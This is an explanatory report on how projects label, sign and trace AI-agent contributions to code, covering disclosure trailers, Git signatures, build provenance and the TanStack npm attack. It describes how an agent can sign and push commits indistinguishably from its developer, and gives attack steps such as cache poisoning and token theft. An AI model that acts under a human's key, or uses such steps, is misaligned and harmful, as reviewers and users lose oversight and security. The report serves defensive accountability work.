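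When a commit is made, the harness is running and its settings identify the model. After the session, a reader has only the commit message and the code, which a person may have edited in the meantime. Horikawa and colleagues therefore recommend that projects require disclosure, for instance through a trailer that automated tests check for before a merge. They also want the makers of agents to record attribution in a form that survives later edits, such as signed commit metadata. An ordinary trailer can disappear when a hosting site combines several commits into one. The automated test would have caught the omissions in the Lean project but not the false credits from Visual Studio Code.

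### Debian leaves it to contributors

Debian, a volunteer-run operating system based on Linux, encourages contributors to disclose AI assistance but does not require it. Its developers chose this position in August 2026 from eight proposals about AI, as Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records. They ranked the options, and the winner beat every other one head to head, including "none of the above". It also expects contributors to understand, review and test what they submit, whatever tools they used.

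Two of the losing proposals also allowed AI but included more disclosure. Under one, contributors should disclose a tool that had generated or substantially assisted a significant part of their work. It lost to the winner by 203 votes to 148. Under the other, AI-assisted work should be marked in a suitable place, such as the commit message, though contributors could judge when minor tools counted. It lost by 232 to 115.

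Only one proposal included an explicit rule that any use of AI for Debian work "must be disclosed", with disciplinary action for violations. It lost to the winner by 272 to 127, and to "none of the above" by 230 to 176. But it also included a request to avoid AI altogether and a ban on people using it to draft messages to one another, so its defeat is weak evidence about support for a disclosure rule alone. The developers never voted on disclosure separately. They clearly rejected a complete ban, which needed a three-to-one majority over "none of the above" but lost to it by 257 to 144.

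According to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, reviewers still have only the changed lines to go on, as they did a year ago. The same is true for the security team and for people who rebuild Debian's packages elsewhere. The criticism is fair, but a compulsory rule might have helped them less than they would hope. Careful contributors would have labelled their work, and everyone else's would still have been a matter of guesswork.

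### What the labels are for

A label is most immediately useful to reviewers. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026) asks for disclosure so that reviewers understand the context and can apply the right amount of scrutiny. If Ben knows that an agent wrote the limiter, he might check whether the tests could ever fail, or ask Ada to explain the refill rate instead of assuming that she chose it.

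Yet Kubernetes forbids the trailers that other projects require. Kat Cosgrove's *[ANNOUNCEMENT] Updates to the AI usage policy* says contributors must disclose AI use in the pull request description, but may not list an AI tool as a co-author, co-sign commits with one, or add an Assisted-by trailer. The project holds the human author responsible for understanding every change. Keeping AI out of the commit avoids suggesting that Ada shares that responsibility with her agent, and Ben still gets the information when he needs it. But people who later read the Git history without seeing the pull request will miss the disclosure.

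In July 2026, kernel developers argued about whether naming the model helps those later readers. Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, proposed in *\[PATCH\] coding-assistants* (2026) to shorten the kernel's trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM". He wrote that naming the model gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. In his reply, *Re* (2026), Corbet, the documentation maintainer, recalled two reasons for the longer form. If a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, or a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw, developers could find the commits it might have affected. He would not guess whether either use would prove valuable.

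Both uses depend on fairly complete labels. A search of the Lean repository for agent commits would have missed 1,990 of 2,778. Finding the work of one faulty model would have been even harder, because usage records for that project and a related workspace list 18 models. That is a reason to name the model in each commit, since the model would be hard to identify later from the code. The long list also shows how much bookkeeping the rule requires when agents hand work to one another.

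Other developers thought the amount of help mattered more than the brand. In a message that Brauner quoted in a further *Re* (2026), one suggested adding comments to the tag, with examples ranging from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Konstantin Ryabitsev had his agent write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", from which Ben would learn far more than from a version number. Brauner preferred to drop the kernel-wide rule and let the maintainers of each part of the kernel decide.

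Corbet circulated the shortened version again on 22 July, nervous about setting policy without a consensus. He mentioned that at least one maintainer was already stripping the tags from patches before applying them. A contributor could therefore disclose everything without the final history showing it. Someone else proposed abolishing the requirement because the data were flawed and had no clear purpose. Another message headed *Re* preserves the exchange in which Kroah-Hartman objected that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas and would become more so.

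Researchers want labels because, without them, studies measure only the AI use that people choose to reveal. Horikawa and colleagues advise treating such figures as a minimum. More complete data would benefit the public, but that gives an individual contributor little reason to label her work, especially if doing so counts against her.

Stigma may be the hardest objection to answer, because it affects whether the labels are accurate. If maintainers reject labelled patches unread, they penalise honest contributors and teach others not to disclose. One of Debian's losing proposals tried to prevent this by calling disclosure a courtesy and saying it did not subject the work to different standards. But reviewers want the label partly so that they can treat the work differently. A project can reduce this conflict by promising to read labelled patches more closely and never reject them automatically,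 though contributors would have to believe the promise.

In October 2026 the kernel developers settled on a compromise. LPAR quotes the news site LWN as reporting that the requirement for Assisted-by tags "will be removed", but that maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches. The developers suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) treats the change as done, while Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes it as a proposal.

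Like the Kubernetes rule, this helps the reviewer but makes later investigation harder. LPAR complains that when serious defects appear, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced them. A patient investigator could often still trace a commit to its cover letter, because the kernel's mailing lists have public archives, but she could no longer find every labelled commit with one search of the Git history. Small changes may leave even less of a record, because a single patch often has no cover letter. One developer was content to put the note below the line of three dashes in the patch email, but Git discards that text when a maintainer applies the patch.

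## Commit signatures and what a key proves

Anyone can type a sign-off in Ada's name or delete a note about her agent. Her commit signature is harder to forge, because making one requires using her private key. Some teams therefore refuse unsigned commits, and GitHub puts a "Verified" badge beside commits whose signatures pass its checks. Those checks concern the key, so the badge is not a judgement on the code, though it is easy to mistake for one.

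### What Git signs

When Ada runs "git commit -S", Git assembles the commit without its signature: the tree, parent, author and committer lines, followed by the message. It passes this text to a separate program, which returns a signature. Git then stores the signature in the commit's "gpgsig" block, as its manual describes. To check the signature later, Git removes it from the commit and tests it against the remaining text.

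The tree line in the signed text depends on every file in the snapshot, so changing one character of rate_limit.py invalidates the signature. The parent line depends on every earlier commit, back to the start of the project. Ada's signature therefore also covers years of other people's work, though nobody would take her to be vouching for it. Her trailers are covered too, because they are part of the message. Verification will fail if someone removes her Assisted-by line after she signs, but it doesn't test whether the line was true.

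A commit's signature doesn't cover anything outside the commit, such as Ben's approval and the test results. Git includes the signature when it computes the commit's identifier, so adding a signature later creates a new commit. Routine operations can also remove a signature. For example, GitHub's "rebase and merge" button puts modified copies of the commits on the main line. GitHub can't sign the copies for Ada because it doesn't have her private key, so the copy of her signed commit is no longer signed by her.

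### From a key to a name

Git supports three signature formats, and each has its own way of connecting a key to a person.

The owner of a PGP key types a name and email address into it, and other people can certify the key by signing it with theirs. Without such certificates the name is only a claim, because anyone can generate a key labelled "Ada". In an example in Git's manual, the checking program, GPG, reports a good signature from "Eris Discordia" and then warns that nothing shows the signature belongs to her. Users can assign trust levels to keys, and Git requires at least "marginal" trust when it checks signatures during a merge. For other checks, according to Git's configuration manual, it accepts a key whose trust is "undefined" unless the user has set a higher minimum.

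SSH keys, which many programmers already use to log in to servers, contain no certified name, so the verifier keeps a file of allowed signers, with an email address and a public key on each line. Git fully trusts a key on the list and rejects any other, even if the signature is mathematically correct. A project that accepts only signed commits can store this file in its own repository, so that only people with a listed key can add new ones. The file can also record when each key was valid, so Ada can replace her key without invalidating her old commits.

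X.509 relies on the kind of certificates that websites use. An authority, often the developer's employer, issues a certificate stating that a key belongs to the developer, and anyone who trusts the authority can accept that statement. Sigstore also uses this format and issues short-lived certificates.

All these methods depend on someone having decided who owns the key. That person could be Ada's employer, a colleague who signed her PGP key or the maintainer of the allowed-signers file, and none of them needs to have seen the commit.

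### What the "Verified" badge leaves out

GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes how the site checks PGP and SSH signatures against public keys that users have added to their accounts. For X.509 signatures, it uses the same list of trusted authorities as Mozilla's browsers. GitHub says the "Verified" badge lets other people be confident that changes come from a trusted source. This overstates what the badge shows. Anyone can open an account and upload a key, so a new user can submit malicious code with a "Verified" badge. The check doesn't cover what the code does, who wrote it, or whether anyone has read it.

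GitHub's "Verified" badge doesn't show that the named author agreed to the commit. If Ben records a commit with Ada on the author line and signs it with his own key, GitHub marks it "Verified" by default. If Ada turns on an optional setting called vigilant mode, GitHub marks Ben's commit "Partially verified" instead, because his signature doesn't guarantee her consent, and marks unsigned commits in her name "Unverified". Without the setting, an unsigned commit has no mark, so readers have to notice that the badge is missing.

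*GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits*, a blog post from June 2025, describes how a developer copied the Copilot agent's committer details from a repository's history and used them on a handmade commit. The result looked like Copilot's work apart from the missing badge. The developer's organisation required signatures, but Copilot's agent didn't sign its commits at the time, so the developer had to switch the requirement off before accepting a genuine contribution from it. The post recommends relaxing the rule, on the grounds that code review, security scanning and a well-protected build do more for security. That is reasonable if the aim is to catch bad code, but a signing rule would have stopped the fake commit.

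GitHub also keeps the badge on a commit after its signing key is no longer in use. The site used to check signatures on demand, so a commit could lose its badge if there was an outage or its author replaced her key. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* describes the remedy, a permanent, dated record that the site makes when it first verifies a signature. This helps a developer who changes jobs, but it also keeps the badge on commits signed with a stolen key. If someone signs a commit with Ada's stolen key on Monday and she revokes the key on Tuesday, Monday's commit stays "Verified". An investigator can look up when GitHub checked the signature, but would also need to know when the thief got the key.

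### Who signs in practice

Most authors whose names appear on signed commits have never signed one with a key of their own. When someone edits a file or merges a pull request in a browser, GitHub creates the commit and signs it with its own PGP key, known as web-flow. Mockus scanned 5.87 billion commits in World of Code, a research archive that mirrors public repositories, and found signature headers in 1.03 billion of them, or 17.59%. PGP accounted for 98.96% of the signatures, SSH for 1.02%, and X.509 and Sigstore together for 0.02%. GitHub's own signatures probably explain much of PGP's lead.

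Mockus then read the key identifier in each PGP signature and paired every key with the author names on the commits it had signed, which produced about 44.9 million key-name pairs. The web-flow key was in 30.4 million of them and a second platform key, which Mockus doesn't name, was in another 12.6 million, so two keys accounted for 95.9% of the pairs. That figure is a share of pairs, not of signed commits. A developer who signs a thousand commits with her own key and merges one pull request in her browser adds one pair to each key's total.

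To separate personal keys from shared ones, Mockus set aside every key that had signed for more than about 50 names. Only 2,651 of the 586,011 keys were over the limit. The study then grouped together names that seemed to belong to one person, which left 62.6 million authors:

| Signatures on the author's commits | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,638,625 | 49.0% |
| Only from platform keys | 31,475,971 | 50.3% |
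| At least one from a personal key | 465,398 | 0.74% |

About 98.5% of authors with any signed commit had signatures only from a platform. A signature on a typical author's commit therefore shows that GitHub or a similar service created the commit for a logged-in user. It is a machine attestation, and the user may never have thought about signing.

Some of the personal keys may be shared. Mockus found 86,929 keys that had each been used to sign under exactly two names. For 23,156 of them, or 27%, the two names had no email details or name parts in common and weren't already listed as one person in the archive's records. Mockus concludes that two people shared each of these keys. Some could instead belong to one person using a pseudonym, but a team that relies on signatures to identify people should probably check whether its keys are shared.

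The 0.74% is too low by an unknown amount, because the study linked only PGP keys to authors and missed people who sign with SSH. The 17.59% isn't a current rate, since the archive includes commits from before Git supported SSH signatures or Sigstore existed. Mockus also counted most signatures without checking that they were valid. Of 398 randomly chosen personal keys, only 78 had public keys on a public key server, and 39 of those listed an email address that matched the author's. The paper also stresses that signers aren't typical developers. They tend to be unusually careful about security, so their habits may not show what other developers would do with a key.

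### An agent uses Ada's key

Suppose Ada is one of the few with her own key, an SSH key protected by a passphrase. She types the passphrase each morning, and a program called ssh-agent, which has nothing to do with AI, keeps the unlocked key in memory all day. She has set Git to sign all her commits. Git's manual has described a setting that uses the first key available from ssh-agent, so she may not have chosen which key to sign with.

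The coding agent finishes the rate limiter and runs "git commit". Git assembles the commit text and passes it to the signing program, which gets a signature from ssh-agent. No window opens and nobody has to type a passphrase. The coding agent never sees the private key, but it can run a command that uses it. When the commit reaches GitHub, the site finds Ada's public key on her account and displays "Verified" beside her name.

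The cryptography has worked as designed. If the key is Ed25519, a common type, signing the same bytes twice gives the same signature, so Ada would have produced an identical one by signing this commit herself. An expert examining the signature could not tell which of them ran the command.

Ben needs to know whether anyone understood the code before it reached him, and automatic signing gives him no evidence of that. Ada is arguably still attesting to the commit, because she turned on automatic signing and let the agent run commands on her laptop. An employer might well hold her responsible for whatever her key signs, which would give her a good reason to look after it, but that rule only settles who has to answer for the commit.

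Ada can make her signature more informative by keeping the key away from the agent. She could run the agent in an isolated environment that has no connection to ssh-agent, let it make an unsigned commit, read the changes, and then replace the commit with a signed version. Ben could treat her signature as evidence of review only if he knew she worked this way, because a commit signed after an hour's reading looks the same as one signed automatically.

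### What a touch shows

A hardware security key makes it harder for an agent to sign unnoticed. It is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that stores the private key and can require a touch before each signature. An agent can request a signature but can't touch the device, so a signature that required a touch is good evidence that somebody was there. Because the private key is stored on the device, a thief who copies the files on Ada's laptop doesn't get it.

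The touch doesn't show what that person believed she was approving. Most of these devices have no screen, so Ada relies on the laptop to tell her what she is about to sign, and the agent runs commands on that laptop. If the agent requests a signature just as she is committing something of her own, she may approve the wrong one. Repetition is probably the bigger problem. If the agent makes forty commits a day and the device blinks for each, Ada will soon touch it without checking what she is signing.

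Each touch of the key would be better evidence of review if Ada were asked for fewer of them. The agent could leave its small commits unsigned, and Ada could read the finished work and sign only the last commit. Because of the parent line in that commit, the earlier ones couldn't be changed without invalidating her signature. A project that requires a signature on every commit rules this out and encourages automatic signing, which gives reviewers the least information.

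Many computers also have a built-in chip, called a TPM, that can hold keys. The chip makes a key hard to copy, but it doesn't by itself require a touch, so an agent with permission to use the key can still sign. Garrett (2026) estimates in *What do we do with keys?* that extracting a key from a TPM costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most.

Hardware can't protect a private key that an attacker can calculate from the public key. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, and said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer post-quantum standards were unaffected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from US government guidance that Ed25519 is probably among the weakened algorithms, and advises moving to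 a new type of SSH key. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not say that any algorithm has been broken. If Valsorda is right, a well-funded attacker might eventually be able to forge Ada's signature, but the agent on her laptop can already obtain a genuine one.

### Recording who pushed the commit

Git creates commits on Ada's laptop, and she then has to push (send) them to GitHub. She must log in to do so, so GitHub can identify the account that pushed each commit, whatever names the commit contains. In October 2026, GitHub began keeping a lasting record of that account, which it displays beside the author and committer (*Push attribution for commits in limited public preview*, 2026). The preview is open only to GitHub Enterprise customers.

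GitHub has a new optional rule, "Committer must match pusher", that blocks a push if the committer's email address isn't one that the pusher has verified. It is meant to stop an intruder who takes over a junior employee's account and submits commits under a senior maintainer's name. As GitHub describes it, the rule would also seem to stop a developer from pushing a branch that contains new commits recorded by someone else, which could annoy teams that share branches.

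For Ada's rate limiter, the three kinds of evidence would look like this:

| What happened | Author line | Badge by default | Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada wrote, signed and pushed the code | Ada | Verified | Ada |
| An agent on Ada's laptop wrote, signed and pushed it | Ada | Verified | Ada |
| An intruder in Ben's account typed Ada's name | Ada | None | Ben |
| An intruder in Ben's account also had Ada's signing key | Ada | Verified | Ben |

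In the last row, push attribution exposes a forgery that the badge alone would not reveal, but only if the thief can't log in as Ada. GitHub lets people use the same SSH key to log in and to sign, so anyone who steals such a key can appear as Ada in all three columns.

The first two rows are identical because the agent can use Ada's login as easily as her key. The new rule wouldn't stop the agent either, since Ada's address matches her account. GitHub could tell the two cases apart if the agent pushed from its own account, but the record would still identify only the account that pushed the code.

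## Build provenance with Sigstore and SLSA

The shop's servers run a file that a build service made from Ada's commit, and her signature on the commit doesn't cover that file. Build provenance is meant to close this gap with a record, signed by the build service, of which source the file was built from. The open-source project Sigstore provides tools for signing the record. Another, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), specifies what the record should contain and how well the build must be protected.

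### Signing without a key to keep

A build service could sign with its own private key, but somebody would then have to store that key safely for years. Sigstore uses a login instead. Suppose the shop builds its software on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running tests and builds automatically. The shop's release workflow, a script of build steps stored in the repository, would sign as follows:

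1. The signing program creates a private key and a matching public key in memory.
2. It gets an identity token from GitHub. This is a short signed message, in a format called OpenID Connect (OIDC), that names the workflow and its repository. A person signing by hand would get a token by logging in with Google, Microsoft or GitHub, and it would contain her email address.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with proof that it holds the private key. As Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* explains, Fulcio checks the token against the issuer's published keys and then issues a certificate linking the public key to the workflow. It also enters the certificate in a public log.
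4. The program signs the file, or a statement about the file, and destroys the private key. The certificate expires within minutes.
5. It sends the signature, the public key and the file's hash to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which adds the time. Anyone can read a transparency log, and nobody can remove an entry from it unnoticed.

A customer's software can later verify the file by checking that the certificate came from Fulcio and names the expected workflow, that the signature matches the file, and that Rekor recorded the signing while the certificate was still valid. The certificate will have expired long before most people install the file. Without the recorded time, a verifier couldn't distinguish a signature made during the few minutes the certificate was valid from one made years later by somebody who had kept the key.

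A thief who copies the build machine's disk the next day will find no signing key on it, but the shop and its customers have to trust several other parties instead. GitHub must issue the workflow's token only to that workflow. Fulcio's operator must protect its key, which, as Chainguard points out, is a shared root of trust for everyone who uses the service. Rekor's operator must record the time honestly, and Sigstore's *Security model* says that faking a timestamp is much easier over a short period than over a long one.

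If an intruder obtains the workflow's token and uses it to sign malware, Fulcio will issue a genuine certificate and Rekor will record a genuine signature. Sigstore therefore tells owners to monitor Rekor for signatures made under their identity. To detect the attack, the shop would have to notice an entry for a release it never made.

### What the build service signs

For provenance, the build service signs a statement about the file in a format called in-toto. A statement has a subject (the file), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself). For the release that contains Ada's rate limiter, it might look like this, with invented values and plain names in place of the web addresses that real statements use as identifiers:

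```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "orders-api-2.4.0.tar.gz",
    "digest": {"sha256": "5f1c09be..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "GitHub Actions workflow",
      "externalParameters": {
        "workflow": {
          "repository": "myorg/orders-api",
          "path": ".github/workflows/release.yml",
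          "ref": "refs/heads/main"
        }
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "uri": "myorg/orders-api",
        "digest": {"gitCommit": "e47a1d6..."}
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "GitHub-hosted runner"}
    }
  }
}
```

The subject includes the file's hash, so the statement still matches a renamed copy but not an altered one. A verifier uses the predicate type to interpret the predicate, so the same outer format can hold other claims, such as the result of a vulnerability scan.

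A signed envelope holds the statement encoded as text, a label for the type of content, and one or more signatures. Each signature covers both the text and the label, so nobody can pass off the same bytes as a different type of document.

In the example, the build service claims that it produced the file with this hash by running release.yml on commit e47a1d6 from the main branch. The statement doesn't name an author. If Ada had typed the token bucket herself, or an intruder had added a back door to it, only the identifiers and hashes in the statement would differ. A verifier can look up the commit and read its author line, but Git never checked that the line was accurate.

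The omission is deliberate, because SLSA's guiding principles include trusting code rather than individuals. Anyone can analyse code, whereas people make mistakes and lose their passwords. Build provenance is therefore the attestation about Ada's change that differs least when an agent writes the code. But the principle depends on somebody analysing the code, and an accurate record of where a file came from is of limited use if nobody has read the source.

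Some people also want provenance to include authorship. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* describes how a build can collect the Assisted-by trailers from recent commits and copy them into the predicate under "externalParameters", where SLSA allows extra fields. This would help anyone who has the file but not the Git history. The service's signature wouldn't make the trailers more reliable, but readers might well trust them more in a signed build record than in a commit message.

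### The three build levels

SLSA's current specification, version 1.2, defines three levels for builds. A separate set of levels covers how changes enter the source repository. Each build level demands more of the system that produces the file:

| Build level | What it requires | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces provenance | Honest mistakes, such as releasing a file built from the wrong branch; anyone can still forge the record |
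| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | An outsider who builds a malicious file elsewhere and passes it off as the project's own |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the means of signing out of their reach | An attacker who uses one build to tamper with another, or who steals the signing identity during a build |

The attack on Codecov, a code-testing company, shows what level 2 is for. The attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded the company's software. According to SLSA, provenance would have shown that the file hadn't been built in the expected way from the expected source, though customers would have had to check the provenance.

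At level 2, the build service signs the record, but the project's developers control the steps that run during the build, so anyone who can influence those steps can compromise the result. At level 3, customers rely on the service to prevent such interference. They have to trust the service, although SLSA's draft *Build Environment track* would let them check the integrity of the environment in which a build ran.

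The levels don't measure code quality or address a producer who releases malicious software on purpose. A file's level also doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies, so the shop could build its rate limiter at level 3 even if it includes a library that somebody compiled on a laptop.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. TanStack is a group of open-source libraries for web applications. The malicious versions came out of TanStack's own release process with valid provenance, without anyone stealing an npm password.

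TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) gives an almost minute-by-minute timeline of the attack, which began late on 10 May with a commit in the attacker's own copy of a TanStack repository. The commit added about 30,000 lines of bundled code and listed its author as "claude", with an invented email address. The commit had nothing to do with Anthropic's model, but a count of AI commits by author name could have included it.

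The next morning, the attacker opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build". TanStack's ordinary tests didn't run because no maintainer approved them. But a separate workflow that measured the size of the libraries did run the attacker's code. It used a setting called pull_request_target, which skips that approval and gives the workflow access to the main repository's shared resources.

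That code planted altered files in a cache of downloaded packages that GitHub Actions keeps to speed up later builds. The attacker then emptied the pull request and closed it, so anyone who looked at it afterwards would have seen no changes.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache, and the malware searched the memory of the process running the build for an identity token it could use to publish to npm, then sent the malicious packages straight to the registry. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because its tests had failed. A second merge, about a minute after the first, set off the same sequence, and the two batches reached npm roughly six minutes apart.

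Outside researchers reported the attack about half an hour after the first malicious package appeared. The malware stole credentials from any computer that installed it and used them to infect other packages the victim maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the namespaces of the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also hit that day, though an outside investigation found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

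Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity detected the attack, reported that the malicious packages had valid provenance at SLSA's build level 3. SLSA (2026) agrees that the provenance was valid but disputes the level. It says that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, and that a level 3 service must prevent one build from poisoning another's cache and prevent build steps from accessing the signing identity.

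The SLSA project has an interest in showing that its highest level, level 3, would have worked, but TanStack's postmortem supports its argument. TanStack found that the unsafe workflow, the poisoned cache and the stolen token were each necessary to the attack, so isolating the cache would have stopped it. Isolation wouldn't have fixed the unsafe workflow, which is outside SLSA's scope. Level 3 also wouldn't have helped if the attacker had persuaded a maintainer to merge the malicious code, because the build service would have built it as written.

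The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow, the main branch and GitHub's build service. The service could detect those facts, but not that the workflow was running code TanStack did not mean to run.

Checking the workflow results as well as the provenance could have exposed the attack. Both workflow runs failed, yet packages appeared on npm while they were running. SLSA suggests an alert for this combination, which standard provenance checkers don't look for. The alert would have worked only because the attacker carelessly broke the tests. TanStack acknowledges that malware that left the tests passing could have kept spreading for hours longer.

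Independent rebuilding offers stronger protection. A second party builds the same source on its own machines and compares the results, so a file altered by a poisoned cache in the original build would show up as a difference. This requires a build that produces identical output every time, which many projects can't manage. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* also warns that rebuilding doesn't address problems in the source, so two matching builds could both contain the same back door.

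### How registries use provenance

The attackers needed only the token because TanStack used trusted publishing. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish a package, and npm accepts that workflow's short-lived identity token instead of a stored password that could leak years later. But critics quoted by InfoQ (2026) warn that a compromised workflow can publish every package tied to its repository. TanStack says that trusted publishing "has no per-publish review".

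Provenance helps only if somebody compares it with what they expected. SLSA suggests that a registry could refuse an upload built from the wrong repository, or that the program installing a package could refuse one from an unknown build service. *Verified Builds*, a guide for companies that want to enforce such rules, recommends checking the signing workflow, the source repository, the branch or tag, and the build service. It notes that checking only for a valid signature would accept a file signed by anyone in the transparency log. These checks help against impostors, but the malicious TanStack packages would apparently have passed all four.

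Eleven days after the attack, GitHub, which owns npm, made a human approval step generally available. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes how a workflow can upload a finished package to a queue instead of releasing it. Nobody can install the new version until a maintainer approves it and passes a two-factor authentication challenge, such as a code from her phone. A maintainer can also restrict a workflow to the queue, so that npm rejects its attempts to publish directly. The workflow's identity token can't be used to approve a release.

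If TanStack had used the queue for every package, the stolen token could only have added the malicious versions to the queue, where they would wait for approval. The maintainers would probably have noticed 84 versions they hadn't planned to release. A single malicious version uploaded during a planned release would be harder to spot, because the maintainer would be expecting a version to approve.

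Staged publishing is still optional. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), every trusted workflow has been able to use the queue by default since September, and maintainers have to choose direct publishing separately for each configuration. The approval button stays disabled until npm has scanned the package for malware. InfoQ (2026) notes that a package must already exist on npm before anyone can stage a new version, so its first release can't go through the queue.

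Approving a staged release is a personal attestation, but npm doesn't define what the maintainer is vouching for. She can inspect the package first but doesn't have to. Like a touch on a hardware key, the two-factor challenge shows that somebody with her second factor was present, and it can become just as automatic. A project can have hundreds of packages (TanStack has 295), and soon after the launch, maintainers with many packages in one repository complained about having to approve them one at a time.

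People who install a package also can't tell from its provenance whether anyone approved it. The build service signs the statement before the package reaches the queue, so the statement can't include the later decision. npm does keep a history of which versions were approved, rejected or left waiting, and shows it to the package's maintainers.

PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, also supports trusted publishing. A Python project can require human approval on GitHub by tying its publishing job to a protected "environment", which holds the job until someone approves it. That person authorises a job to run, whereas an approver using npm's queue can examine the exact file that users will download.

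### Could an agent's host be the builder?

In the shop's arrangement, the agent writes code and a separate service builds it. An agent can also run the build and publish the result itself. No independent service then observes the build, so SLSA provenance exists only if the agent's host, the program or machine that runs the agent, produces it.

ScopeBlind asked on SLSA's issue tracker whether the project would recognise such hosts as build platforms. The company makes protect-mcp, a tool that signs a receipt for each action an agent takes. Its proposal maps the receipts to the fields of a provenance statement. The host becomes the builder, the first and last receipts give the start and finish times, and the chain of receipts in between lists the build steps. In its example, an agent installs the dependencies, then builds and tests a package, but cannot publish it because a rule reserves publishing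 for humans. The receipts would also record that refusal.

ScopeBlind says that its receipts already satisfy levels 1 and 2, and that keeping the signing key in a secure chip would satisfy level 3. The claim for level 1 is plausible, since that level requires little more than a record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service, and an agent's session on Ada's laptop isn't one, even if the laptop signs everything. The claim for level 3 is weaker still, because a secure chip protects the key from copying but doesn't isolate one build from another, as level 3 requires. An agent's host is also poorly suited to isolation, since the agent routinely runs commands that nobody chose in advance.

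Another proposal on the same tracker, razashariff's *Proposal*, suggests four levels for the provenance of the agent itself, from an agent of unknown source at level 0 to one whose code, tools, model and configuration all have level 3 provenance. This could help the shop decide which agent to install. It wouldn't establish anything about a particular file the agent later built, just as a compiler with well-documented origins can still compile malware. The proposal is marked "Done" on the tracker, but the current specification, version 1.2, has no levels for agents.

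The most substantial answer came from a developer with the username arewm, who drafted a format called "agent-commit". It adapts SLSA provenance by treating the creation of a commit as a build. An agent-commit statement describes the agent's model, tools and sandbox rules, any work it handed to other agents, and the files, network connections and processes that a monitoring program observed. It would cover what happened before the commit, while the shop's ordinary provenance starts at the commit.

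Supporters of signed receipts wanted to include them in this format. arewm, quoted by tomjwxf (2026) in *docs(agent-commit/v0.2): document ResourceDescriptor byproduct pattern*, objected that the receipts come "from a different identity". If the builder copied them into its own signed statement, it would seem to vouch for events it hadn't checked. arewm suggested that the builder include only the receipts' hash and location, so that a verifier could fetch them and check their signature separately.

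tomjwxf wrote this up as a change to the draft, with the receipts signed by a supervising program whose key the agent can't reach. arewm never merged the change itself. While preparing version 0.3 in April 2026, arewm added sign-offs to every earlier commit, which gave all of them new identifiers and closed tomjwxf's pull request. tomjwxf was glad to see that the idea had made it into the new version anyway. The format is still one developer's draft, and SLSA has not made agent hosts a recognised type of builder.

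## Signed records of an agent's working session

The build service's record starts at Ada's commit, which holds only the finished rate limiter. The commit doesn't show what Ada asked for, which guidelines the agent read or what it tried first, and a plain-text trailer adds at most the name of a model. Suppose the agent set each customer's bucket to refill at ten tokens a second. If Ben wants to know six months later why it chose ten, he will no longer have the session to consult.

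The TODO Group, an association of companies' open-source offices, imagines an auditor or customer asking such questions months after a merge. Rerunning the agent wouldn't answer them, because the same prompt can produce different code, so somebody has to collect the evidence while the agent works.

### From a transcript to a signed statement

Kainan and Hershman work at JFrog, a company that sells registries for storing software packages. Their proposal, Agentic Process Evidence, would handle Ada's change as follows:

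1. A recording program attached to the agent's harness writes a log of each session. It can listen for events that the harness emits, read the harness's own transcript, or sit in the path of the model and tool calls. The log contains Ada's prompts, the agent's reasoning and replies, and each tool call with its result.
2. After Ada or the agent commits the change, the program uploads the logs to a registry and computes the SHA-256 hash of each one.
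3. The program writes a statement in in-toto's format, which build services also use. The subject is the commit, and the body lists where each log is and what its hash should be.
4. The program signs the statement and stores it in the registry.

An investigator could then go from the commit to the statement and on to the logs. If a tool turned out to be malicious, she could also search the logs for its name and find the commits it may have affected.

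If Ada amends or rebases her commit after the program has signed, Git gives the commit a new identifier, and the statement refers to a commit that no longer exists in the project. Kainan and Hershman therefore recommend that the statement refer to the commit that reaches the main line.

The format requires some of this information and leaves the rest optional:

| Information | Required for code development? | Paper's example |
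|---|---|---|
| Commit's location and hash | Yes | Commit bf02510 |
| Type of process and its result | Yes | Code development, completed |
| Harness name and version | Yes | Cursor 3.5.33 |
| Model | No | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Location and hash of the session logs | Yes, at least one | Three logs |
| Tools and guidelines | No | Read, Write; development guidelines |
| Accountable owner | Yes | ada@myorg.com |
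| Human reviewers | Only if a developer worked with the agent | ada@myorg.com |
| Start, end and creation times, and the program that created the statement | Yes | Just under 20 minutes of work |

Naming the model is optional, which is odd because the paper criticizes commits for not identifying it. The likely reason is that the recording program can't always determine which model was used.

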